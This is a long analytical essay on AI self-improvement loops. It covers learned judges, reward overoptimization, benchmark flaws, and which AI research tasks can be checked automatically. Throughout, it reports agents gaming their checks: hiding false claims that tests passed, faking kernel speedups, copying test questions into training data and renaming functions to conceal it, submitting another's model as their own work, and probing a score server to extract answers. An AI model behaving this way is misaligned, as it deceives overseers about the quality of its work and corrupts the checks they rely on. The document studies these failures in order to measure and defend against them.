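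Letting the judge reason also helps. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, trained judges to write out a check of a solution before answering yes or no. Using such a judge to choose among many solutions raised accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 73% to 93.4%. The training relied on known answers, but a judge trained on these easy problems also raised accuracy on harder competition problems, from 28% to 44.6%. This kind of transfer would help a self-improvement loop whose problems keep getting harder.

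Combining several weak judges can produce a stronger one. Song and colleagues found that requiring an answer to pass three kinds of self-check gave the largest Qwen-2 model a gap of 3.65 points, compared with 2.51 for the best single check. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) describes Weaver, a system that gives more weight to the judges it estimates to be more accurate. Weaver needs few correct answers to make these estimates.

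The basic idea is that accurate judges agree with each other more often. Let *a*<sub>*i*</sub> be twice judge *i*'s accuracy minus 1, and *m*<sub>*ij*</sub> twice the rate at which judges *i* and *j* agree minus 1. If their mistakes are independent and equally common on right and wrong answers, *m*<sub>*ij*</sub> = *a*<sub>*i*</sub>*a*<sub>*j*</sub>, so three judges are enough to work out

*a*<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup> = *m*<sub>12</sub>*m*<sub>13</sub> / *m*<sub>23</sub>.

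Suppose judges 1 and 2 agree on 62% of answers, judges 1 and 3 on 74%, and judges 2 and 3 on 66%. Then *a*<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup> = 0.24 × 0.48 / 0.32 = 0.36, so judge 1 is right 80% of the time, assuming it does better than chance. This calculation doesn't require knowing any of the correct answers. But if the judges share blind spots, as Iyengar's often did, their agreement makes them look more accurate than they are.

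Weaver used its combined judges to choose among answers from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. This brought average accuracy to 87.7%, about the same as OpenAI's o3-mini, a model with much more training in reasoning. Other developers had already trained many of the judges on human preferences or known answers, so Weaver combines outside information.

The strongest case is *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), in which Shao, Luo and colleagues trained a model to grade proofs written in ordinary language. Human experts first scored proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the grader learned to find faults and predict those scores. Because a grader can predict the right score while inventing faults, the researchers trained a second model to check whether the reported faults were real. They then used the grader's scores as rewards to train a model that writes proofs.

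As the proofs improved, they became harder to grade. Shao and colleagues therefore ran the grader many times on each new proof and had the second model check the faults it reported. A proof received a low score if the second model confirmed enough of the faults, and full marks if repeated attempts found no real fault. They then used these automatic labels to train a better grader, and in the last two rounds the automatic labels replaced human labels entirely. With a lot of computing per problem, the finished system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90.

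### Whether judges replace human judgment or store it

Most of these judges apply judgment that people supplied in advance as scores, preferences, reference answers or criteria. Like a set of tests, such a judge can be reused, perhaps for several rounds of improvement, before people have to add anything. But it is useful only while the new work resembles what the experts had in mind, and a successful loop keeps producing work they haven't seen.

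DeepSeekMath-V2 shows that a model that grades proofs can sometimes produce new training labels by itself. Using more computing on each proof made the labels good enough to train the next grader, so improvements in grading helped produce further improvements. This worked in mathematics, where a proof is either right or wrong and reported faults are usually easy to confirm. Davidson and colleagues distinguish such problems from aesthetic ones, where a model may recognize better work but nobody can measure quality objectively. Choosing a research problem seems closer to an aesthetic problem, at least until the results come in, and no comparable training loop has succeeded there.

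A decisive test would use a field without a verifier, such as choosing AI research projects. Experts would train an initial judge, which would then be used in two loops. One loop would run for several generations without new human labels, while the other would receive new expert labels in every generation. Researchers would compare each loop's judge's predictions with how the newest proposals turned out, and keep those outcomes out of both loops. If the judge without new labels stayed as accurate as the other while the proposals kept improving, its loop would no longer need people for judgment. If it fell behind and recovered only when experts added new labels, the loop would have been relying on the experts' original judgment, which was useful for only a limited number of generations.

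## Whether an automatic check stays reliable when systems are optimized against it

A program that checks results, like a learned judge, can fail on work its developers didn't anticipate. A self-improvement loop keeps whatever scores highest, including results that score well only because of a flaw in the check. Raising the score without achieving what it should measure is called reward hacking, and it doesn't require any intention to cheat. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

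### Choosing the best of many by a noisy score

Suppose an agent writes many versions of a program and a test scores each one. The versions' real quality varies with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the test adds random error with a standard deviation of 5. Scores then have a correlation of 0.89 with real quality, which looks like a good test. If quality and error are independent and both follow a bell curve, a version that scores *s* points above average is really better than average by about

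*s* × 10<sup>2</sup> / (10<sup>2</sup> + 5<sup>2</sup>) = 0.8*s*.

The other fifth of the winner's lead is error. That share stays the same however many versions are tried, but the error grows from an average of 3.4 points for the best of ten to 7.2 for the best of 1,000. Trying more versions still produces a better winner.

The outcome changes if one version in 1,000 exploits a flaw that gives it full marks regardless of its quality. Someone who inspected 100 versions chosen at random would miss the flaw nine times out of ten, but any such version among the candidates wins. The last column assumes that these versions are of average quality.

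| Candidates | Winner's real lead without the flaw (points) | Error in the winner's score without the flaw (points) | Chance that a candidate exploits the flaw | Winner's average real lead with the flaw (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13.8 | 3.4 | 1% | 13.6 |
| 100 | 22.4 | 5.6 | 10% | 20.3 |
| 1,000 | 29.0 | 7.2 | 63% | 10.7 |
| 10,000 | 34.4 | 8.6 | more than 99.9% | 0.0 |

With the flaw, the top-scoring version out of 1,000 is worse on average than the top-scoring version out of ten, and the top-scoring version out of 10,000 is no better than one picked at random. Reinforcement learning can make this happen sooner, because rewarding versions that exploit the flaw makes them more common.

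### The overoptimization curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured a similar rise and fall with learned judges. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a judge with six billion weights instead. It chose the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and they trained smaller judges to predict its choices. They then optimized a language model against a small judge and used the large one to check whether the answers had really improved.

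They measured the amount of optimization by *d*, the square root of the KL divergence, which expresses how far the model's answers have moved from those of the original model. For choosing the best of *n* answers, the divergence is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. The real gain followed

*R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

for the best of *n*, and

*R* = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*)

for reinforcement learning. In both formulas, *α* reflects how much each step of optimization helps at first, and *β* how quickly that benefit shrinks. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*) and returns to zero at twice that distance. With made-up values of *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.2, the peak comes at the best of about 1,400 answers, and the gain disappears only at about 200 billion.

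The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger judges had a smaller *β*, so optimization could go further before quality fell. Normally distributed random error can't explain the fall, because with such error a higher score would still mean a better answer on average. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the judge was trained on. For example, a judge that has learned to give longer answers higher scores may keep doing so after extra length stops improving them.

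Later work confirmed the curve and added a limit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate judge. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the gain depends on the amount of training data. If a judge learns from *M* comparisons and the optimizer may use a divergence of *K*, the attainable gain grows roughly as

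√min(log *M*, *K*).

Once *K* exceeds log *M*, more optimization doesn't help without more comparisons. Doubling the gain then requires raising *M* to the fourth power, so a developer with 1,000 comparisons would need about a trillion. The formula closely fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, so the trillion figure extrapolates far beyond the tested range. The formula also assumes that developers choose the comparisons without knowing which answers the system will later have to choose between. Fresh comparisons of the newest answers might work better.

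### Cheating in self-improvement loops

Checks that run as ordinary programs have flaws too. Zhang and colleagues, who built the Darwin Gödel Machine, used it in a separate experiment to fix a fault in a language model. In long sessions, the model sometimes wrote that it had run tests and that they had passed, when it hadn't run any. A program looked for these false claims and scored each new agent from 0 to 2. One agent got a perfect score after only two modifications by making the false claims undetectable instead of stopping them. Selecting agents by score alone would have favored it over another agent that scored 1.67 by honestly solving part of the problem.

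In AIDE², cheating became less common as the loop went on. Srikanth and colleagues had its agents speed up kernels, timed each kernel on its own, and then used it in training three models to see how much of the speedup remained. The original agent produced false speedups in 55% of 38 cases, the version from step 47 in 39%, and the final version in 32%. The human-built agent's rate was 39%, so the final version beat it by only about three cases. The fall from 55% to 32% is more convincing, though 38 cases is a small sample.

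The final agent also repaired a scoring script that had crashed on every test case whenever one failed. The repair was helpful, but an agent that can change its own scoring could also make it more lenient.

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* reports much higher rates across three leading models and thousands of runs. In 73.8% of kernel optimizations and 46.8% of programming contest optimizations, the score the agent could see improved but its results on hidden tasks did not. The overall rate rose from 26.4% after ten steps to 57.8% after 100. Some of these cases are probably lucky scores, as in the best-of-*n* example, rather than deliberate tricks, but the loop would keep the unhelpful change either way. Having the agent criticize its own work cut the rate on kernels by 17 to 19 percentage points in some cases, but it didn't help consistently on the contests and sometimes made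 things worse.

The rate probably rose in these runs because the agent was working towards a score it could see, so more steps within a run gave it more chances to find a flaw. It probably fell in AIDE² because AIDE² chose between agents by their results on hidden data, where an agent that relied on such flaws would have done badly.

Many widely used tests have flaws that a model can find. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, examined 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks and found that leading models could cheat on 323 of them (16%) when given only the task description. If a model could honestly solve half of all the tasks, including half of those 323, cheating on the other half of the 323 would raise its score from 50% to 58%. A self-improvement loop could easily count that gain as a substantial improvement in ability.

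### Code that passes tests and code that people accept

A check that covers only part of what people want can also reward the wrong thing, even if no one exploits a bug. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared automatic test results with a careful review of one agent's code on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The reviewers looked for missing functions, tests and documentation, and for poor formatting and code quality. The code often worked but wasn't usable without further changes. *METR Research Update*, a discussion of the study, warns against reading much into the exact numbers because there were so few tasks.

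METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) is larger and better controlled. Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked version of SWE-bench. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had previously accepted. They didn't know whether a person or one of five models had written each patch. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR scored the models relative to that rate.

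Even so, the models' acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below their test scores, and METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass. Some of the rejected patches had poor style, but others broke different parts of the program or didn't fix the problem. The tests rejected valid patches for only one of 27 problems.

The study gave the models one attempt and no feedback, so it doesn't show that they are unable to satisfy a maintainer. The newest model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now old. There is weak evidence that test scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than maintainer acceptance, but most of that difference disappears when the comparison includes only the leading model at each date.

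Epoch AI had estimated that only 5% to 10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified were flawed. This estimate is compatible with METR's result, because a test can correctly detect whether a patch fixes one bug without measuring whether the patch is good enough to keep.

The company Cognition tried to close this gap with FrontierCode, a benchmark built around maintainers' own standards. Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026) reports that more than 20 maintainers from 36 projects helped create it. The best model in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4% on the hardest part. The Context's *FrontierCode* (2026) reports that, by Cognition's count, wrong solutions pass 81% less often than on SWE-Bench Pro, another coding benchmark. Checks can therefore become much more accurate, but only after experts have worked out what the checks should measure.

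### What the remedies cost

Hiding the check is one of the defenses that takes fewer resources. Zhang and colleagues saw more cheating when agents could read the code that scored them. But hidden tests need data that developers can't also use for training, and they become less reliable the more they are used. When developers use a hidden score to choose the best of 99 rewrites, the winner's score will tend to be too high. Srikanth and colleagues therefore had to test AIDE²'s agents again on other benchmarks, although testing an agent already took far more resources than proposing one.

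Using several measures helps if their flaws differ. In the best-of-*n* example, suppose a second test has its own flaw, which one version in 1,000 exploits. If the two flaws are unrelated, only one version in a million exploits both, and the chance of finding a version that passes every test by exploiting flaws among 10,000 candidates falls from almost 100% to 1%. A second measure at least doubles the work of checking, and it may be much slower than the first. For example, running a kernel inside a real training process takes longer than timing it alone. It is also hard to find measures whose flaws are unrelated. Iyengar's judges often accepted the same wrong answers.

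Developers can also replace a test once systems have adapted to it. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that SWE-bench Verified no longer measured progress among the best coding models (Baker, 2026, *Passing tests are not enough*). OpenAI blamed poorly designed tests and contamination, meaning that models had already seen some of the material in training.

The theory suggests that repeatedly retraining the judge has diminishing returns. Gao and colleagues estimate that retraining it *k* times on fresh human comparisons would add *βd* log *k* to the real gain from reinforcement learning. Going from eight rounds to 16 would therefore add only as much as going from one to two, but would take eight times as many new comparisons if every round needed the same number.

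A new test also has to be hard to exploit. For one set of coding questions, Anthropic balanced true and false labels at every difficulty level so that a model couldn't guess the label from the difficulty. AI may reduce the work this takes. Zhong and colleagues developed a method that hardens tests without anyone repairing each task by hand. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* notes that flaws in benchmarks are easier to detect than they were a short time ago.

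Formal specifications offer the strongest protection, because a sound proof checker rejects false proofs however many a system tries. But Keles's objection still applies, because someone has to state the right thing to prove. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input, and perhaps limit the running time. Like a set of tests, a specification can be reused once an expert has written it. Nobody knows how to write one for "this change makes the agent a better researcher." Chen and colleagues also distinguish whether a check is reliable from whether its criterion is still the right one.

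Human spot checks can detect both wrong criteria and unexpected tricks. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one cheat when 1% of results are cheats, a reviewer must inspect about 300 random results. Inspecting the winners is more efficient, because selection concentrates the cheats there. AIDE² accepted seven of 99 rewrites, so at $200 a review, reading only those seven would have cost $1,400 instead of $19,800. A reviewer could also start with suspicious jumps in score, such as a perfect score after two modifications.

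Even a few reviews can be expensive compared with the work they check. *Good Ideas Are Already Abundant* (2026) puts the cost of the language model for one of Anthropic's automated researchers at about $4 an hour, excluding the computing for its experiments, compared with $150 for a human researcher. Human reviewers also make mistakes, as when the maintainers rejected 32% of patches that their projects had once accepted. Reviewing only a sample may not be enough when a change can fail in many ways. Der Spiegel reports that Anthropic's developers still had to check AI-written code line by line in 2026, when AI wrote more than 80% of their code.

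### Whether checking stays cheap

The cost of a check depends partly on how many results it can test before systems learn to exploit it. If a team spends $20,000 building and repairing a test that works for a million results, that adds 2 cents per result. If the test works for only 1,000 results, it adds $20 per result, even though running the test may take the same fraction of a second in both cases.

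Checking is most likely to stay easy where a short rule captures the whole goal, as with a proof of a well-chosen theorem, or where the real outcome is quick to measure. Elsewhere, an automatic score may be easy to compute but soon become too inaccurate to act on, so people have to keep finding its flaws and deciding what it should measure instead. Models can take over some of that work, and if they improve at it as fast as they improve at exploiting tests, the need to maintain checks need not stop self-improvement from compounding. Until then, an automatic score isn't enough to show that a task is easy to verify.

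## Which AI research tasks can be checked automatically

Only some AI research fits Catalini's and Patel's descriptions of it as a field where results take little effort to check. A computer can time a kernel in seconds, but finding out whether a research problem was worth choosing can take years, and many tasks fall somewhere in between. Five questions help to sort these tasks. They overlap with the properties in Wei's verifier's law but also cover the amount of computing and the step from small models to large ones.

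### A sorting procedure

1. Do people agree on a measure of success? If not, the task needs human judgment.
2. How long does one check take?
3. How much computing does one check use?
4. How well does a small test predict the full-scale result? If it predicts well, the small test can replace the full one, and only the small test's time and computing matter.
5. Can a system raise the score without doing what people want? If it can, and experts have to keep repairing the test, the task still needs judgment even though a program computes the score.

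AI research tasks fall into three groups: those with quick automatic checks, those with slow automatic checks, and those that require judgment. Roughly, a check is quick if it takes less than a day and less than $100 of computing. With $1 million to spend on quick checks, a self-improvement loop could test at least 10,000 proposals. The same budget wouldn't cover a single check that required a $3 million training run.

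Suppose an agent proposes a new way for a language model to keep track of word order. The agreed measure is how well the trained model predicts text held back from training. The agent could raise this score by making the model bigger, so the test has to limit the model's size. Training a small model with the change might take an hour and a few dollars. But some changes help small models and not large ones, so the company eventually has to train a large model too. The change is therefore slow to check, although nobody has to judge the result.

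The table sorts thirteen tasks in this way. Hyperparameters are settings that developers choose before training, such as how far the weights move at each step. Post-training turns a base model, which only continues text, into a useful assistant. Alignment research aims to make AI systems behave as people intend.

| Task | How to check a result | What can go wrong | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel optimization | Time the kernel and compare its output with the correct one | The speedup may disappear in real training | Quick |
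| Bug fixing | Run the project's tests | Code that passes may still be unusable | Quick |
| Reproducing papers | Rerun the code and compare the numbers | The agent may copy the answer from saved files | Quick |
| Hyperparameter search | Train a model with each setting and measure its predictions | The best settings can change with model size | Quick for small models, slow for large ones |
| Post-training to a fixed benchmark | Train the model and run the benchmark | The agent may train on the test questions | Quick for small models, slow for large ones |
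| Diagnosing failed runs | Apply the fix and see whether the fault returns | Some faults appear only in large or long runs | Quick if the fault is easy to reproduce, otherwise slow |
| Data selection | Train a model on the chosen data and test it | Large models may benefit from different data | Slow |
| Architecture changes | Train models with and without the change | The gain may vanish in larger models | Slow |
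| Building training tasks | Train a model on the tasks and test it on others | The model may learn to fool the grader | Slow |
| Designing evaluations | Experts decide whether the test measures the right thing | Flaws may stay hidden until systems exploit them | Judgment |
| Interpreting results | Researchers weigh the possible explanations | Several explanations may fit | Judgment |
| Choosing problems | Wait to see what comes of the work | Nobody learns what the rejected problems would have led to | Judgment |
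| Alignment research | Run benchmarks for known failures | Unknown and rare failures have no benchmark | Quick for some known failures, judgment for the rest |

The diagnosis of a failed training run can be checked quickly when the failure can be reproduced on demand. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude changed one setting at a time until it found the debugging option responsible, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the usual two to three days. If a model instead turned out slightly worse than expected after weeks of training, testing each possible explanation might require another long run.

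Interpreting results is harder to automate. If a change raises a benchmark score by two points, the model may have improved, or test questions may have leaked into its training data. More experiments can rule out some explanations, but someone has to think of them and decide when the evidence is good enough. Kirgis and colleagues, who had researchers grade agents' answers to open-ended questions, similarly argue that an agent can't optimize a score to find out which hypotheses to consider, what evidence would settle a question, or when to abandon an approach and start over.

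### What agents can do where checks are quick

Agents already complete large projects when checking the results takes few resources. METR (2026) found that agents inside AI companies could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, such as rewriting existing programs, finding security holes and making code faster. They were much weaker on problems requiring strategic judgment.

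Anthropic has measured progress by giving every new model the same test. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

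The 52-fold speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code was, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speedup of real training. If a program can be made to run 52 times as fast, at least 98% of its original running time was avoidable. Code that engineers have spent years optimizing, like Google's for Gemini, has far less avoidable time left to remove. The comparison between models is more informative because they all started from the same code.

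CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce published research. The agent receives a paper's code and data, works out how to run the code, and answers questions about the results. With Anthropic's coding agent, scores on the hardest version rose from 42% for Claude Opus 4.1 to 78% for Claude Opus 4.5, according to the leaderboard entry *Claude Code*. The maintainers then corrected some grading errors by hand and declared the benchmark solved, as they explain on their main leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*.

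Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, examined the agents' logs more closely and found errors in 15 tasks and shortcuts in 20, such as saved files that already contained the answer. These flaws had been hard to notice because earlier, weaker agents didn't get far enough to run into them. The shortcuts don't fully explain the high scores, though. The best agent scored 100% on a corrected version with 39 tasks, and agents did about as well on 19 further tasks, mostly from other fields.

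The agents still needed the outside check. In repeated runs, five of them were right 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of 32%, and their confidence was no better than guessing at separating right answers from wrong ones. Even when an agent matches a paper's numbers, the paper's conclusions may be wrong.

RE-Bench consists of seven engineering problems from machine learning research, which human experts have also attempted under time limits. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that on AI research tasks, agents from 2024 and 2025 beat human experts under short time limits but lost to them under longer ones. Newer agents do much better. In METR's logs, compiled in Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench*, the success rate was 62% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 97% for Claude Opus 4.6. These figures count each attempt only as a success or a failure, so they don't show how much better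 the best agents could do.

Post-training is closer to improving a successor. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a small base model, a target benchmark and ten hours on one Nvidia H100 chip, with the chip time costing up to about $30. The agents had to find the training data and write the training code themselves. Across four base models and seven benchmarks, the best agent raised the average score from 7.5% to 23.2%, while the developers' post-trained versions scored 51.1%. Showing the base models a few worked examples raised the average to 18.1%, so much of the agents' gain probably came from teaching the models to answer in the right format.

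More recent agents have narrowed the gap. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol raised the average score of Qwen3-4B, one of the four base models, from 4.5% to 36.5%, compared with 44.8% for the official version. The agent's version beat the official one by 93.5% to 84.0% at calling other software with exact inputs, which a program can check. In creative writing, which a learned judge scores, the agent's version reached 13.6% and the official one 49.2%. But a learned judge also scores the health advice benchmark, where the two were almost level, so the type of check doesn't fully explain the difference. Beating an official version on one benchmark is easier than replacing it, because the official version has to be good at many things.

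Agents can easily cheat on the score. The agent with the highest average in the original study also broke the rules most often, with 12 violations flagged in 84 runs. It sometimes copied test questions into its training data and once renamed the functions to hide this. Another agent gave up on training and submitted the official version as its own work. Rank and colleagues used a language model to look for such cases, so even this automatic check depends partly on a learned judge.

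These benchmarks also do not represent AI research as a whole. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) divide the work into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analyzing the results, and note that current benchmarks focus mainly on software engineering. High scores are therefore good evidence that agents can do work that is quick to check, but weak evidence of how much of AI research consists of such work.

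### When the check is a full training run

A full training run produces a score without human judgment, and measuring the finished model may take only minutes. But the model has to be trained before it can be measured, so the training is part of the check.

The computing needed for a training run grows roughly in proportion to *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of weights in the model and *D* is the number of tokens it trains on. Suppose a model with 300 million weights takes one hour to train on one chip that costs $3 an hour. A model with 300 billion weights, trained on 1,000 times as much text, needs a million times as much computing, which costs $3 million at the same price. Using 10,000 chips shortens the run to about four days but doesn't reduce the total computing. Testing 100 ideas would therefore cost $300 on the small model and $300 million on the large one.

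Companies therefore test most ideas on small models first. How much this helps depends on the correlation *ρ* between an idea's gain at small scale and its gain at full scale. If the gains follow a bell curve, the idea that does best among 100 in the small test will on average beat a typical idea at full scale by about

2.5*ρ* standard deviations.

At *ρ* = 0.9 this is about 2.3 standard deviations, and at *ρ* = 0.3 it is 0.75. Running two ideas at full scale and keeping the better one would gain only 0.56 on average, and would cost $6 million instead of $300. An unreliable small test can therefore be well worth using. But it can't confirm that the winning idea works at full scale, so the company still has to pay for a large run before relying on the idea.

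*MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contains 140 tasks in which an agent must improve one part of a machine learning system, such as its architecture or the rule that updates its weights, and show that the improvement holds in at least three settings. Scaling down the experiments makes many slow checks quick, and running every task takes about 705 hours on an H100 chip, or five hours per task. To make these small tests more trustworthy, the team accepted a scaled-down experiment only if it ranked existing methods in the same order as the published results. This safeguard is weak when there are few methods to rank. With three methods, an experiment that ranked them at random would pass one time in six.

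Scores are scaled so that the worst existing method for a task gets 0 and the best gets 50. The best human-designed methods average 42.6 rather than 50 because different methods do best in different settings. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 36.0. It beat the human methods on optimization, by 50.1 to 41.3, but trailed them in scientific applications, by 28.2 to 43.3. More capable models have since appeared, so the gap may now be smaller.

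Several agents, especially the weaker ones, scored higher when asked to tune an existing method than when asked to invent one. In one experiment, more searching with an evolutionary method maintained or raised the score in settings the agent could see, but the score in a hidden setting fell. Lyu and colleagues rejected models that were too large, because some agents had improved their scores by adding weights instead of finding a better method.

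In another experiment, agents decided how to use a limited amount of computing. On five tasks about training language models, an agent normally got three full tests of a model with 345 million weights. Here it could use the computing from two of those tests for up to 20 smaller ones, choosing the model size and amount of text for each. Only one of the five agents, GPT-5.4, did better with this freedom. Claude Opus 4.6 used its budget aggressively and did worse. Slow checks therefore require some judgment again, because someone has to decide which small tests are informative and which ideas to test in a large run.

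### Making an open problem scorable

Some tasks need judgment only because nobody has worked out how to score them. In alignment research, for example, human supervisors may not be able to tell which of an AI system's answers are right if the system becomes more capable than people. Researchers study a smaller version of this problem. A weak model labels examples, with some mistakes, and a stronger model trains on those labels. The aim is for the stronger model to perform as well as if it had trained on correct answers.

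Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, scored each method by the share of the performance gap it recovers,

PGR = (*a* − *a*<sub>weak</sub>) / (*a*<sub>strong</sub> − *a*<sub>weak</sub>),

where *a* is the strong model's accuracy with the method, *a*<sub>weak</sub> is the weak model's accuracy, and *a*<sub>strong</sub> is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct answers. If the weak model gets 60% right and the strong model could reach 80%, a method that gets it to 75% has a PGR of 0.75.

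Wen and colleagues also needed a weak model that did better than chance and a strong model with plenty of room to improve on it. They chose models with 0.5 billion and 4 billion weights so that each training run took less than two hours. In the main task, the models predicted which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Some test examples came from different collections than the training examples. A separate server held the correct answers and returned only a score.

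Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% within five days. The agents worked for a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000. They designed and ran all the experiments, but people had chosen the problem, the models, the data and the score. People also gave each agent a different broad direction to explore. Without these directions, the agents soon concentrated on a few similar ideas and achieved less.

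The comparison somewhat favors the agents because they could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so the test data guided their search. In an extreme case, an agent trained many copies of a model from different random starting points, kept the one that happened to score best, and used it to train the next. Agents also worked out the correct answers to individual test questions by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. In coding tasks, they ran the code to see whether it worked, which made the weak model's labels unnecessary. The researchers hadn't predicted any of these tricks, and when they tried to fix the test, agents found new ones.

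Wen and colleagues therefore tried two of the agents' methods on different tasks. The better one worked in both mathematics and coding, while the other worked only in mathematics. They also used Anthropic's production training system to try a method on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model. The method had recovered 78% of the gap on small models, but here it raised the score by only half a point, which could easily be noise. They suspect that they didn't draw out the larger model's knowledge well enough, and one attempt doesn't rule out the method working at that scale. Still, although the study made an open question quick to check on small models, those checks didn't predict the result on the larger model, which is the one Anthropic would need in practice.

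### What moves a task between groups

A better set of tests can make small results more reliable. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents reduce ten kinds of bad behavior, including deception and telling users what they want to hear. For each kind, a method's score was the geometric mean of its results on three to five benchmarks, which is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement. A method that closed 80% of the gap to a perfect score on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would therefore score zero, compared with 53% under an ordinary average. One further benchmark was hidden from the agents.

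The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic's summary. They also worked on the hidden benchmarks and on models up to 4.7 times as large. When the agents had only one benchmark, the result didn't carry over in this way. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8. Within about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. People again chose what to measure, but the experiment is direct evidence that a model can help train a stronger one when the goal is measured by a score.

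But automatic checks can miss side effects. Chen, Wen and Kirchner rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but their tests had only 200 or 300 questions each, so losses of up to about 11 to 13 percentage points could go undetected. All ten chosen methods made the models worse at following precise instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Detecting losses half as large would take about four times as many questions, which is feasible for small models, but someone has to notice that the test is too weak.

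Slow checks can become quick if computing gets cheaper or small tests get better at predicting full-scale results. Cheaper computing alone would take a long time to make large training runs quick to check, because cutting the cost from $3 million to $100 means halving it about 15 times. Better prediction could have a much larger effect. A company that records how ideas performed at both small and full scale can learn which small tests to trust, though a new kind of idea may not follow the old pattern.

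Automation may also help build training tasks. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) presents a way to produce large numbers of post-training exercises that agents can run and learn from. Checking that an exercise runs is quick, but finding out whether agents learn anything useful from it takes a training run.

Tasks can also become harder to check, as when systems learn to exploit a quick check or all get nearly full marks on it. More capable systems may also fail in ways that take longer to measure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner note that some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so observing them reliably takes many long runs. They worry that alignment will therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues warn of a worse outcome,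 in which automated research produces convincing safety assessments that are badly wrong because many alignment tasks are hard to supervise. This could happen even if the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone.

Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck in alignment research to shift from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can improve on without exploiting them. Designing such evaluations requires judgment. One good evaluation can guide hundreds of hours of automated work, as theirs did, but open problems will become automatically checkable only as fast as people, or eventually models, can design scores that stay accurate when agents optimize for them.

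## Whether skill at checkable tasks carries over to judgment

Practice on checkable tasks might also improve models' judgment, so that they learn to design good evaluations even if nobody can score the designs automatically. If so, people's judgment will limit self-improvement much less than it does now. Greenblatt expects a fair amount of this transfer. Most of the evidence comes from testing models on work that requires judgment. These tests can show whether judgment is improving, but not whether practice on checkable tasks is the cause, because a new model usually also differs from the last in size and data.

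### Long tasks and judgment tasks

METR summarizes a model's ability as a time horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, define this as the time people typically take on tasks that the model completes with 50% success. They fit a curve in which the chance of success on a task that takes people a time *t* is

1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*β*</sup>),

where *h* is the horizon and *β* reflects how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of eight hours and a *β* of 1, a model would complete half of all eight-hour tasks and 80% of two-hour tasks.

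Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that METR's time horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold a year. Their update adds much longer tasks and some that depend on judgment. Models did worse on the judgment tasks than on coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article.

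In one of the judgment tasks, models design new evaluations and METR's researchers score them. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff didn't consider any of the evaluations useful. It also reports that METR now rates models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Both statements can be true if the bar isn't usefulness to METR, since a design could be competent enough to pass and still not be worth running. The higher rating suggests that judgment improved during the year, but the ratings have no unit, so nobody can compare the improvement with the tenfold growth in task length.

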